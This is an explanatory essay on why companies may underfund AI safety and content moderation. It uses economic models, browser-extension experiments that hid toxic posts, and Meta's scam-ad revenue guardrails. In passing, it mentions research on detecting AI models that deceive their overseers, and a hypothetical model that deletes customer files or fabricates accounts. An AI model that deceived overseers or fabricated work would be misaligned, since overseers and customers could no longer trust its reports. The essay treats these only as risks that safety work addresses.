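# How incentives decide which AI safety and content moderation work gets funded

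## Why a company may fund too little safety work

AI companies and online platforms decide, within the law, how much money, staff time and computing power to put into reducing the harm their products cause. At an AI company, this safety work consists of research, safety training, testing, monitoring and incident response. At a platform, most of the work is content moderation, which means finding posts, messages or advertisements that break the platform's rules or the law, and removing, demoting or labelling them. There are several economic reasons to expect a company to spend too little on either kind of work, even if its managers are neither careless nor malicious.

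A company spends too little on safety when it spends less than would be best for everyone taken together, including victims as well as customers and shareholders. A small budget alone does not prove under-investment, because some safety work is poor value and a platform that removes too much content hurts people whose posts broke no rule.

### The work and the money

Much of the work is routine. Labellers mark comments as abusive or harmless, and engineers use many thousands of these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new text automatically. When a user reports a fraudulent seller, a reviewer at the platform checks the account and decides whether to close it. AI companies use similar labels for detoxification, which means reducing the abusive or hateful text that a model produces. Safety training includes detoxification and also teaches the model to refuse to help with crimes.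 Before a release, testers do red-teaming, which means trying to provoke the model into dangerous behaviour. After the release, other staff watch for misuse and deal with problems.

Long-term safety research, such as work on how to detect that a model is deceiving the people who oversee it, has no release date and can need a lot of computing power. Its benefits are also harder to see than those of content moderation, because nobody can point to the accident that a research project prevented, whereas a manager can see by evening whether the queue of user reports has shrunk.

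Advertising funds most large platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $63.06 billion of that came from advertisers, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Over the year, the number of ads shown rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%, which together account for nearly all of the 26% growth in advertising income. People see more ads when they stay longer and come back more often, so platforms track engagement: time spent, posts viewed, clicks and return visits. Moderation can raise or lower income, because removing posts that hold people's attention may reduce the number of ads they see, while leaving those posts up may put off advertisers.

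An AI company mostly sells the use of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Many of these customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion over the same six months on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, and it has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the years ahead, much of which it owes even if demand falls. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Safety researchers draw on the same money and computing power.

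In both kinds of company, the chief executive and a few senior managers divide that pool among teams, and the head of each product decides how to spend part of it. The board of directors can overrule them, so it matters who picks the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement in which a trust whose trustees have no financial stake elects most of the board, while a company of the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This gives its directors legal room to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but doesn't specify how much they should spend.

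### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudulent advertisement took no part in its sale. The platform that sold it has a financial reason to care about her loss only to the extent that it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost business.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a product may cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. If the company spends *s* million dollars on safety, the probability of the accident is 0.1 × e^(−s/5): 10% with no spending, and less with every dollar after that. The expected harm, in millions, is the probability times 100, or 10e^(−s/5). Society as a whole pays for the safety work and suffers the harm, so it does best with the *s* that makes the following sum smallest:

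s + 10e^(−s/5)

The first dollar of spending prevents two dollars of expected harm, and each further dollar prevents less. More spending is worthwhile until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If s is spending in millions of dollars, that happens when 2e^(−s/5) = 1, which gives s = 5 ln 2, or about $3.5 million.

If the company bears only a fraction *a* of the harm, each extra dollar of safety spending *s* saves it 2a × e^(−s/5) dollars, so it stops spending at s = 5 ln(2a).

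| Share of the harm the company bears | Safety spending | Probability of the accident | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.5m | 5.0% | $8.5m |
| 80% | $2.4m | 6.3% | $8.6m |
| 60% | $0.9m | 8.3% | $9.2m |
| 50% or less | nothing | 10.0% | $10.0m |

A company that bears 60% of the harm spends about a quarter of the amount that would be best for society. A company that bears 50% spends nothing, because its first dollar would save it only one dollar, even though it would save society two. The cutoff is exactly half because of the numbers chosen here. If the first few dollars prevented far more harm, every company that bore any of the harm would spend something.

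A company may pay for less than 100% of the harm it causes because victims cannot trace the harm to its source, because the law shields the company, or because the harm is too large for it to cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Victims bear any damage beyond what a company and its insurers can pay, even if a court orders the company to pay in full.

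### Benefits that competitors share

Making the company pay for all the harm it causes would not be enough to fix underfunding, because some safety work is a public good that many people can use without paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), gives television programmes as an example, since one person can watch without leaving less for anyone else. A published method for training safer models and a free toxicity classifier have the same property.

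In a two-company version of the invented example, the second company has the same product and the same risk as the first, and copies whatever the first one learns. Each dollar of research then lowers the risk from both products, so the amount that is best for society doubles to 5 ln 4, or about $6.9 million. The first company still spends only $3.5 million, even if it bears all the harm from its own product, because it gains nothing from the accidents its competitor avoids. Both companies would be better off splitting the cost, but each would rather wait for the other to pay.

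In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) says AI developers could usefully share tests for dangerous behaviour, reports of accidents and near misses, training methods, and even compute. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models in 2025, but Felstead worries that companies avoid going further because they fear American antitrust law, under which agreements between competitors are suspect, even where a court would probably allow their plans. That fear can explain only part of the shortfall, since a company doesn't need anyone's permission to publish its own methods. Publishing them also improves its reputation and attracts applications from good researchers.

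Competition can discourage safety work because a developer that skips a test can release sooner. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which a supplier of AI models may also under-invest in safety because its business customers keep part of the gain from that spending.

### Effort goes where managers can measure it

Externalities and public goods explain why a company's interests differ from society's. A company can also spend less on safety than its own owners would want, because of how it rewards its staff. The standard account is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), which begins with a dispute about tying teachers' pay to test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also stop teaching what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

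In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort between two tasks. Effort imposes a burden C on the worker and brings the employer a benefit B. The employer cannot see effort directly, so she pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per unit of performance on a noisy measure. The noise makes the worker's income risky, and because workers dislike risk, the employer has to compensate them for it. If there were only one task, the employer would only have to weigh the extra effort a higher bonus motivates against its higher cost.

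Suppose instead that she can measure only task 1. The best bonus rate for it is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task makes the other more tiring. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure. The denominator contains the familiar trade-off between motivation and risk, but the subtraction in the numerator is new. When the tasks compete for the worker's attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should lower the bonus on the task she can measure. The more she values the task she can't measure, the lower that bonus should be.

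Holmstrom and Milgrom then take an extreme case. An hour on either task is equally tiring, the worker will put in some hours without any bonus, and the measured task is worth nothing if nobody does the unmeasured one. Any positive bonus moves all the worker's effort to the measured task, which leaves the employer with nothing of value. A penalty makes the worker avoid the measured task and work less overall. With a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to follow instructions. The fixed wage is therefore best for the employer, even if the worker does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, since the homeowner has no good measure of care and attention to detail.

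A product manager at a platform or an AI company can measure usage and revenue more easily than harm that was prevented. A large bonus for growth will therefore draw the manager's attention away from safety, even if the owners want both. The problem can recur inside a moderation team. "Quantity is easy to measure, quality is harder," Holmström said in remarks that MIT Sloan published, and a target for reports closed per hour rewards fast decisions over correct ones.

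In the model, an employer can respond by weakening the bonus or by splitting the jobs, so that one worker gets the measurable tasks and strong incentives while another gets the rest. A separate safety team on fixed pay fits the second remedy. But an executive still has to decide how large that team should be, and that executive may have growth targets too. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016), in *Contract theory*, draw the same lesson for top managers, who may neglect a company's long-term health if their pay depends on short-term cash flow. A more basic problem is that a fixed wage works in the model because the employer tells the worker to do the unmeasured task, and an employer who bears none of the harm has no financial reason to give that instruction.

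### What pushes the other way

More than 11,900 customers pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Dina. If one of the five left because a model deleted its files or fabricated its accounts, Anthropic would soon notice the loss. That gives it a strong reason to pay for reliability, but a much weaker one to protect people whom a customer harms on purpose. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue over those nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. Some of those breaches may have had nothing to do with safety, but the sum gives an idea of how much revenue strict enforcement can cost.

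Reputation works in a similar way, but only if somebody finds out about the harm. Its effect is broader, because a scandal can drive away advertisers and users who were not harmed themselves.

Liability makes a company bear some of the losses it causes outsiders. Meta's operating income fell 37% to $13.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue rose 26% (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the lower profit to both billions of dollars in legal settlements and soaring spending on AI, so the settlements explain only part of the fall. AI companies' liability is less settled. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors it does not know whether the limits on liability in its contracts will hold up. People in and around the industry disagree about how much liability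 restrains companies. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes critics who expect the money at stake in faster progress to prevail, and notes that others, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a check.

Some staff care about safety for its own sake. They resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker, who does a fair amount without any bonus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they came to think the company was failing it. Such people are hard to replace, so they have some influence over the budget. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the same prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, so it is poor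 evidence of what a company will spend.

### Changing the rules

Where these pressures are too weak, a government or a group of companies can try to change the incentives. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules, payments and penalties so that self-interested parties bring about a wanted result. The main obstacle is that the parties know things the designer does not. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* illustrates this with a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Neither knows what it is worth to the other. Erika gains by asking for more than the lowest price she would accept, and Peter gains by offering less than the most he would pay, so some sales that would benefit both never happen. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then under the best possible rules they trade only when the piano is worth at least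 1/4 more to Peter than to Erika.

When a regulator asks an AI company what a safety test would cost, the company knows the answer but has a reason to exaggerate. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when the honest answer is also the profitable one, and much of mechanism design is a search for such rules. Public goods are a particularly hard case, and the Academy notes that paying for them may require taxing potential users.

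Several causes can affect one budget at once, and four questions help to separate them. Who bears the harm? If it falls mainly on paying customers, the externality argument is much weaker. What do managers measure, and does anyone's pay or promotion depend on it? Do competitors copy the work, share its cost, or gain customers by skipping it? And what changed the funding? The last question is often the most revealing, because the timing of a change can help identify its cause. If a budget grows after a lawsuit and shrinks once the case is over, that suggests liability was the cause. If it grows when the company's costs and income haven't changed, financial incentives are a less likely explanation, and someone inside the company may simply have thought the work was worth doing.

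## An experiment that hid toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured how much attention a platform loses when it hides abusive posts. The researchers asked volunteers to install a program that hid toxic posts in their own browsers, so they did not need any platform's cooperation. In their latest revision, from May 2026, they still conclude that a platform loses engagement when it reduces toxicity. The effect sizes below come from the January 2025 draft (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025).

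### Six weeks with the posts hidden

In July 2022 the researchers bought Twitter ads aimed at English-speaking American adults on desktop computers. The ads offered a gift-card raffle or a report on the user's own social media habits. They didn't mention toxicity, because that might have drawn more people with strong feelings about it. The 742 people in the main sample each installed a browser extension, a small program that can record and change the web pages a person sees. For two weeks the extension only recorded. Then, without notice, it began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of the participants, and continued for six weeks. The other 351, the control group, saw everything.

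The extension scored nearly all of the text with Detoxify, a free classifier trained on comments that people had rated. The score, between 0 and 1, estimates the share of raters who would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, though Jiménez-Durán's summary in ProMarket gives the threshold as 0.2. Text without swear words can exceed either threshold. For example, "Women are not as smart as men" scores 0.63. On Twitter, the extension typically hid a toxic post within half a second of its loading, often before the user had scrolled to it, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap.

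The extension hid 6.6% of the content the three platforms served, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. It did not work on participants' phones, so when phone use is included, it hid about 4.4% of the content served to them on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook. The platforms kept serving the treated group as much toxic material as the control group, so the ranking algorithms had not adapted to the hiding.

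The researchers measured how much each person's activity changed from their first two weeks, then estimated the effects by comparing the changes in the treated and control groups. The table shows the results per person per day. The standard error measures uncertainty, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding | Standard error | Change from the average |
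|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Facebook | −1.3 | 0.4 | −9% |
| Minutes on Twitter | −0.4 | 1.0 | −1% |
| Minutes on YouTube | −0.6 | 0.3 | −7% |
| Posts and comments served on Facebook | −16.5 | 2.6 | −23% |
| Posts and comments served on Twitter | +0.2 | 8.1 | 0% |
| Comments served on YouTube | −1.9 | 1.7 | −5% |
| Ads served on Facebook | −2.3 | 0.4 | −27% |
| Ads served on Twitter | −0.6 | 0.3 | −6% |
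| Toxicity of the person's own Facebook posts | −0.011 | 0.006 | −30% |
| Toxicity of the person's own Twitter posts | −0.019 | 0.006 | −25% |
| Minutes on 38 untreated sites | +1.8 | 0.8 | +22% |

The counts of posts and ads include those the extension hid, so they fell because people scrolled less. The Facebook results are strong. On Twitter, the estimate for time is consistent with anything from a loss of two minutes a day to a gain of one and a half, and the fall in ads is borderline.

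Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also combined nine measures of engagement into an index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations (standard error 0.010). They chose this index after the experiment had begun, and the narrower one they had registered in advance fell by 0.032 (0.013). A more cautious calculation, which allows for similarity between one person's days, leaves the overall result significant only at the 10% level, though the Facebook result remains significant at 5%. The loss of engagement is therefore well established for Facebook but less so for the other two platforms.

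To check whether the hiding had also removed political arguments that people missed, the researchers had a language model sort what participants saw into 26 topics. Only two topics, personal finance and films and television, changed measurably, and both grew slightly. The effect was also larger among people who had seen more toxic material before the hiding began, which suggests that toxicity itself helped keep them on the site.

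### The advertising bill

The researchers priced the missing ads at 2022 American rates, $6.72 per thousand on Facebook and $1.74 per thousand on Twitter, and put the two platforms' combined loss at $440 across all users over the six weeks. Per person that is very little. On Facebook, a year of hiding would cost

2.3 ads × 365 days × $6.72 / 1,000 = about $5.64

The standard error gives a range of roughly $3.60 to $7.70. On Twitter the same sum comes to about 36 cents.

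If Facebook showed 27% fewer ads, it would have to charge 37% more for each one to earn the same income, since 1/0.73 is 1.37. Twitter, with a smaller drop, would have to charge only 6% more. If Meta as a whole showed 2.7% fewer ads, a tenth of the Facebook effect, and prices stayed the same, it would lose about $1.7 billion of its $63 billion in quarterly advertising income. Losses of that size could lead a company to limit how much revenue its enforcement teams may cost it, as Meta did with scam advertisements.

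The drop in ads is consistent with the drop in scrolling. In a separate experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025, *Essays on Economics of Media*) found that Facebook shows about 13 ads for every 100 posts and comments. At that rate, users who saw 16.5 fewer posts and comments would see about 2.1 fewer ads, close to the measured drop of 2.3.

But these estimates assume that ad prices stay fixed, and they come from a few hundred people whose friends all still had the ordinary feed. If Facebook hid toxic posts from everyone, advertisers would compete for fewer slots and would probably pay more for each. The angry replies that toxic posts provoke would disappear too, and users would write fewer toxic posts, if the 25–30% fall in the table is a guide. Engagement might then drop further, or it might recover as people driven away by abuse came back. Six weeks is too short to find out, and the experiment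 could not test hiding toxic posts from everyone. The participants were also heavy desktop users recruited on Twitter, and a larger share of them were Democrats than among American Twitter users in general.

### Evidence from other feeds

Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, has twice tested the effect of hiding offensive content, without telling the users involved. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 100,000 users. The first, in 2022, hid only comments that somebody had already reported, so it cut views of offensive comments by just 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments as soon as users wrote them, and Nextdoor kept the offensive ones out of the feed for half the users. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The researchers found no significant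 change in visits, posts viewed, ads viewed or offensive posts written, and they suggest that filtering may be low-risk for platforms.

The Nextdoor trial had far less to hide than the browser experiment, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Nextdoor members join under their real names and addresses, and only about one post view in 1,700 in the control group was of an offensive post. The browser extension hid about one item in 15. The Nextdoor trial found no significant change in ads viewed, but that result is imprecise. Ads viewed fell by 7.5% in the filtered group and 2.9% in the control group, and the range calculated from the published test statistic runs from an 11% loss of ads to a 1.5% gain. The trial therefore rules out a loss as large as Facebook's 27%, at least on a fairly polite platform, but not a loss of several percent.

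A platform can also change the order of posts instead of hiding them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) with 9,386 people over six months. One feed moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another inserted news from reliable outlets. On average across the five, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise on X suggests that some platforms may not have tuned their feeds to hold people for as long as possible. If so, some changes could reduce harm without losing the platform money. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in two of the versions that added or replaced posts. In a study on the network Bluesky, people who saw a more varied mix of posts saw less toxic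 content and enjoyed the platform as much as before, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Enjoyment doesn't sell ads directly, though, so it is weaker evidence about income than active time is.

The largest drop in use comes from an experiment in India. Kalra (2025) studied 8 million users of a video platform similar to TikTok and showed some of them posts chosen at random instead of by the usual algorithm. Their exposure to toxic posts, mostly hatred aimed at minorities, fell by 27%, while their use of the platform fell by 35%. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts that reached them. The 35% drop can't be attributed only to the loss of toxic content, because a random feed also takes away the music, sport and jokes that the algorithm had learned each person liked. The browser extension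 cut toxicity by 73% and reduced people's time on Facebook by only 9%. A platform can therefore reduce toxicity with a much smaller loss of use than it would suffer by giving up personalisation, and a regulator who demanded random feeds would greatly reduce use while removing only about a quarter of users' exposure to toxic posts.

### Curiosity without enjoyment

People spend less time on a feed without toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested whether this means they like it less, using a survey experiment on 4,120 American adults. Participants practised transcribing social media posts, supposedly to see whether they wanted a longer job of the same kind. The second practice post was toxic for some participants and a milder version of nearly the same length for others. In one pair of posts, which differed by a single word, the writer said they hated Black people in the toxic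 version and Mondays in the milder one. In the other pair, the writer either called someone a moron, with a swear word added, or told them they were "very misguided".

Below the post was a link to three comments. People earned nothing for clicking it and it took time, but those who had seen a toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click (standard error 1.5), an increase of 18% over the average. Hatred had a clear effect of 9.4 points, while the 2.8-point estimate for profanity was too small to distinguish from chance in the full sample.

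Participants then stated the lowest pay they would accept for copying out 100 more posts. The lowest bidder would get the job at the second-lowest price, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Those who had seen the racist post asked for $0.62 more (standard error 0.30), against an average of about $13.60. After the insult, the difference was 3 cents. The racist post also lowered entertainment ratings of the posts from 35 to 24 out of 100, while the profane one raised them from 34 to 39.

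So people clicked more after a racist post that they would rather have avoided. An algorithm that learns from clicks would score those clicks as a success. The pay result is fragile because it loses statistical significance when the researchers leave out their pilot participants. Still, nothing in the survey suggests that people wanted less money to read toxic posts, as we would expect them to if more engagement meant more enjoyment.

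A later experiment complicates the case for hiding toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Treated people's symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.05). Hiding a similar number of random posts from some of the control group had no such effect, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts specifically. Treated people also felt lonelier. The researchers think the hidden posts, many from friends or political allies, had kept people in touch with what those around them were arguing about.

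If that holds up, readers may be better off when a platform leaves toxic posts visible, but the posts still harm the people they attack. The experiment measured only the effects on readers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to other research that links online hate speech to violence against minorities, and they suggest covering toxic posts with a warning so that readers can choose whether to open them.

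Hiding toxic posts also affects other companies. The three treated platforms together lost about 2.3 minutes per person per day, while the 38 untreated sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit, gained 1.8. In ProMarket, Jiménez-Durán argues that platforms may under-invest in moderation because they ignore the gain to these other sites. The extra use of Reddit brings in income for another company, but its benefit to society is less clear because nobody was filtering Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts will lose some users to competitors, a problem that comes up again with teenagers in Meta's 2026 child-safety settlement.

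### When moderation pays

SixDegrees, an early social network, already had content rules much like today's in 1998, as Jiménez-Durán notes in an essay for Bocconi University. This suggests that toxic posts don't always raise income, because if they did, a platform with no fines or boycotts to fear would have little reason to remove any.

His own experiments on Twitter, in *The Economics of Content Moderation* (2022), suggest one reason. He reported a random selection of hateful tweets to the company, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The people who had posted them were just as active afterwards and just as likely to post hate again, but the people the tweets had attacked used Twitter more. In a second experiment, he changed users' beliefs about how much Twitter removes, and this did not change how much they valued access to the platform. Moderation can therefore bring in some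 extra advertising income through the people it protects, even if it doesn't change the behaviour of those who post hate.

The browser extension hid posts without telling participants, so they had no sign that anyone was enforcing a rule. Visible enforcement may work differently. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook in which people wrote fewer offending comments after the company removed one of theirs and told them so, whereas quietly hiding a comment had no effect. In the Bocconi University essay, Jiménez-Durán guesses that the most profitable policy may be to leave some toxic content up and let users see that some of it gets punished, an idea he leaves for future research to test. If he is right, a platform has a reason to pay for some visible enforcement, but much less than it would need to enforce its rules fully.

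Another reason to moderate is that many advertisers don't want their brand next to abuse. On Twitter, hiding toxic posts reduced the number of ads served by about 6%, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a 6% fall in the price of an ad. Actual prices have moved much more than that. A thousand ads on Twitter cost about $1.75 in 2022 and $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and many advertisers said they were worried about where their ads appeared. By 2024 the price was back up to $2.23. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who give these figures, take the quick recovery as a sign that advertisers respond only weakly to toxicity. This is weak evidence either way, because the company changed in many other ways in those years. They also cite research in which advertisers did not know that their ads were appearing near misinformation, and so could not object.

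Joint boycotts have also become legally riskier. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, alleging an unlawful boycott, and the federation shut down its brand-safety programme within days. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission let two of the largest advertising agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they did not steer clients' money away from publishers because of political views. A company can still stop advertising on a platform on its own, but losing one advertiser costs a large platform very little. Much of the threat in earlier boycotts came from many companies leaving together.

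### Advertising and subscription income

Advertisers pay for a user's attention whether or not the user enjoys the visit, while subscribers pay only if the service seems worth the price. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) modeled how this difference affects moderation in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*. In their model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate, but a subscription platform removes more content when it does moderate.

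An invented example shows how both can be true. A platform could attract 80 moderate users and 20 extreme ones. Advertisers pay it $4 a month for each user who stays. If it charges a subscription instead, the price is the same for everyone, and people join only if the service is worth at least that much to them.

| Moderation | Worth to a moderate user | Worth to an extreme user | Advertising income | Best subscription income |
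|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing, so they leave | $6 | $80 | $120 |
| Light | $1 | $2 | $400 | $100 |
| Strict | $6 | nothing, so they leave | $320 | $480 |

With advertising, the platform earns most from light moderation, which makes it just tolerable enough for everyone to stay. Strict moderation would please the 80 moderate users far more, but the platform would earn nothing extra from them and would lose the other 20 users. With subscriptions, it earns most from strict moderation because it can charge the moderate users $6 instead of $1.

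Suppose the extreme users would pay $30 for a platform with no moderation. The subscription business would then drop moderation, because it would earn $600 by serving only them. The advertising business would still choose light moderation. Charging users therefore makes a platform more responsive to what its customers value, which helps outsiders only if those customers dislike abuse.

How a platform makes money also affects whether it gains from better classifiers. In Liu, Yildirim and Zhang's model, a subscription platform always benefits from more accurate moderation technology, but an advertising platform may not. An advertising platform that earns the same from every user can lose money when a better classifier catches more rule-breakers, who then leave.

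## Scam advertisements at Meta

Income and safety conflict more directly over scam advertisements than over toxic posts. A platform loses a sale when it blocks a scam advertisement, whereas hiding toxic posts costs it money only indirectly. The victim of the scam, unlike the scammer, usually isn't a paying customer.

In November and December 2025, Reuters published a series of reports on how Meta dealt with this conflict. The Pulitzer Prizes reprints the series in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The reporters drew on internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, policy, engineering and safety staff had written over the previous four years. Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded that the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach to fraud.

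### The income from scams

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods and services. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he would not give a new figure. Early in 2026, Rima Amin, a Meta security policy manager, told a London advertising conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026).

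Meta's revenue that year was $164.5 billion, so Amin's range works out to $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. Reuters found another internal estimate close to that range, which put revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, at about $7 billion a year. The $7 billion is a better guide to Meta's incentives than the $16 billion because it leaves out the doubtful cases. Users saw about 15 billion of these higher-risk ads a day, so Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent each time it showed one.

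The victims' losses are much larger. Meta's safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms played a part in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, links those scams to more than $50 billion in losses. Many of them began with a private message or a free listing, so the ads caused only part of the damage. Meta also calculated that it would cost the company up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses. That is a rough upper estimate of the externality in those markets, and it is more than Meta earned worldwide from the higher-risk ads.

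### How much the enforcement team could block

In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who posed as celebrities or major brands. Reuters found the reason in a document from that year: these scams could upset public figures and advertisers, and so reduce engagement and revenue. But by early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled brands' complaints. It also told safety staff to limit their use of computing power while it spent heavily on virtual reality and AI. Stone said Meta had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

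Automated systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. A short calculation shows what such a threshold implies. Let F be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, L the cost of letting a scammer continue, and p the probability of fraud. A ban costs (1 − p)F on average and inaction costs pL, so a ban is worthwhile when

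p > F / (F + L)

The right-hand side equals 0.95 only if F is 19 times L. That may be true for a company that counts only its own money, because an honest advertiser might have stayed for years, while a scammer brings in income until he is stopped. If L includes the savings that victims lose, a ratio of 19 is much harder to defend. As a milder measure, Meta charged advertisers below the threshold more.

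Meta often let advertisers continue after catching them breaking its rules. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, and some large spenders collected more than 500 flags without losing their accounts. Many scams also fell outside the rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff judged that only 23% broke the company's policies.

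Meta also had a revenue guardrail, a limit on how much revenue an enforcement team could cost the company. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote "Let's be cautious" and pointed out that the limit also covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake.

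Higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If the team had made no mistakes and Meta had lost the full price of every blocked ad, the team could have removed less than 4% of these scam ads. The real limit was probably looser, because the next-highest bidder takes a blocked ad's slot and Meta loses only the difference in price.

Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets give him some support. After a meeting with the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, executives decided to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8% of revenue is nearly 19 times the guardrail, so Meta must have expected to exceed the guardrail, replace most of the lost income, or rely on measures the guardrail didn't cover. But even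 a soft limit makes staff cautious if they have to justify exceeding it.

The later targets were 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. These are shares of a growing total, so the income itself would fall much less than the shares would. The table assumes that each share applies to a full year and that revenue grows 25% in 2026, about the rate in the third quarter.

| Year | Share from scams and banned goods | Meta's revenue | Income from scams and banned goods |
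|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimate) | $164.5bn | $16.6bn |
| 2025 | 7.3% (target) | $201.0bn | $14.7bn |
| 2026 | 6% (target) | $251bn (assumed) | $15.1bn |

On these figures, the share falls by two-fifths in two years, while the income falls by only about a tenth. Stone said in a post quoted by Lazarus that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams, so Meta may now be aiming for a larger cut.

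### Charging likely scammers more

In 2024 Meta began using what its staff called penalty bids in the automatic auctions where businesses compete for advertising slots. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the chance that each advertiser is a fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if that chance reaches 95%. Suspected frauds below that threshold can still bid, but they have to pay more to win. Some then lose auctions they would have won, so fewer people see their ads. The others pay the higher price, and Meta keeps the extra money.

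An invented example shows how this affects income. Suppose the winner of an auction pays just enough to beat the next bidder. In each of three auctions, one honest shop bids $10 per thousand views and another bids $9. A likely scammer also bids in each, up to $12 in the first, $14 in the second and $20 in the third. With no penalty, the scammers win all three and pay $10 each time. If Meta charges suspects 50% more, they must pay $15 to win. Only the third scammer is willing to, so the first shop wins the other two auctions and pays $9 in each.

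| Policy towards likely scammers | Auctions won by scammers | Meta's income |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | $30 |
| Pay 50% more | 1 | $33 |
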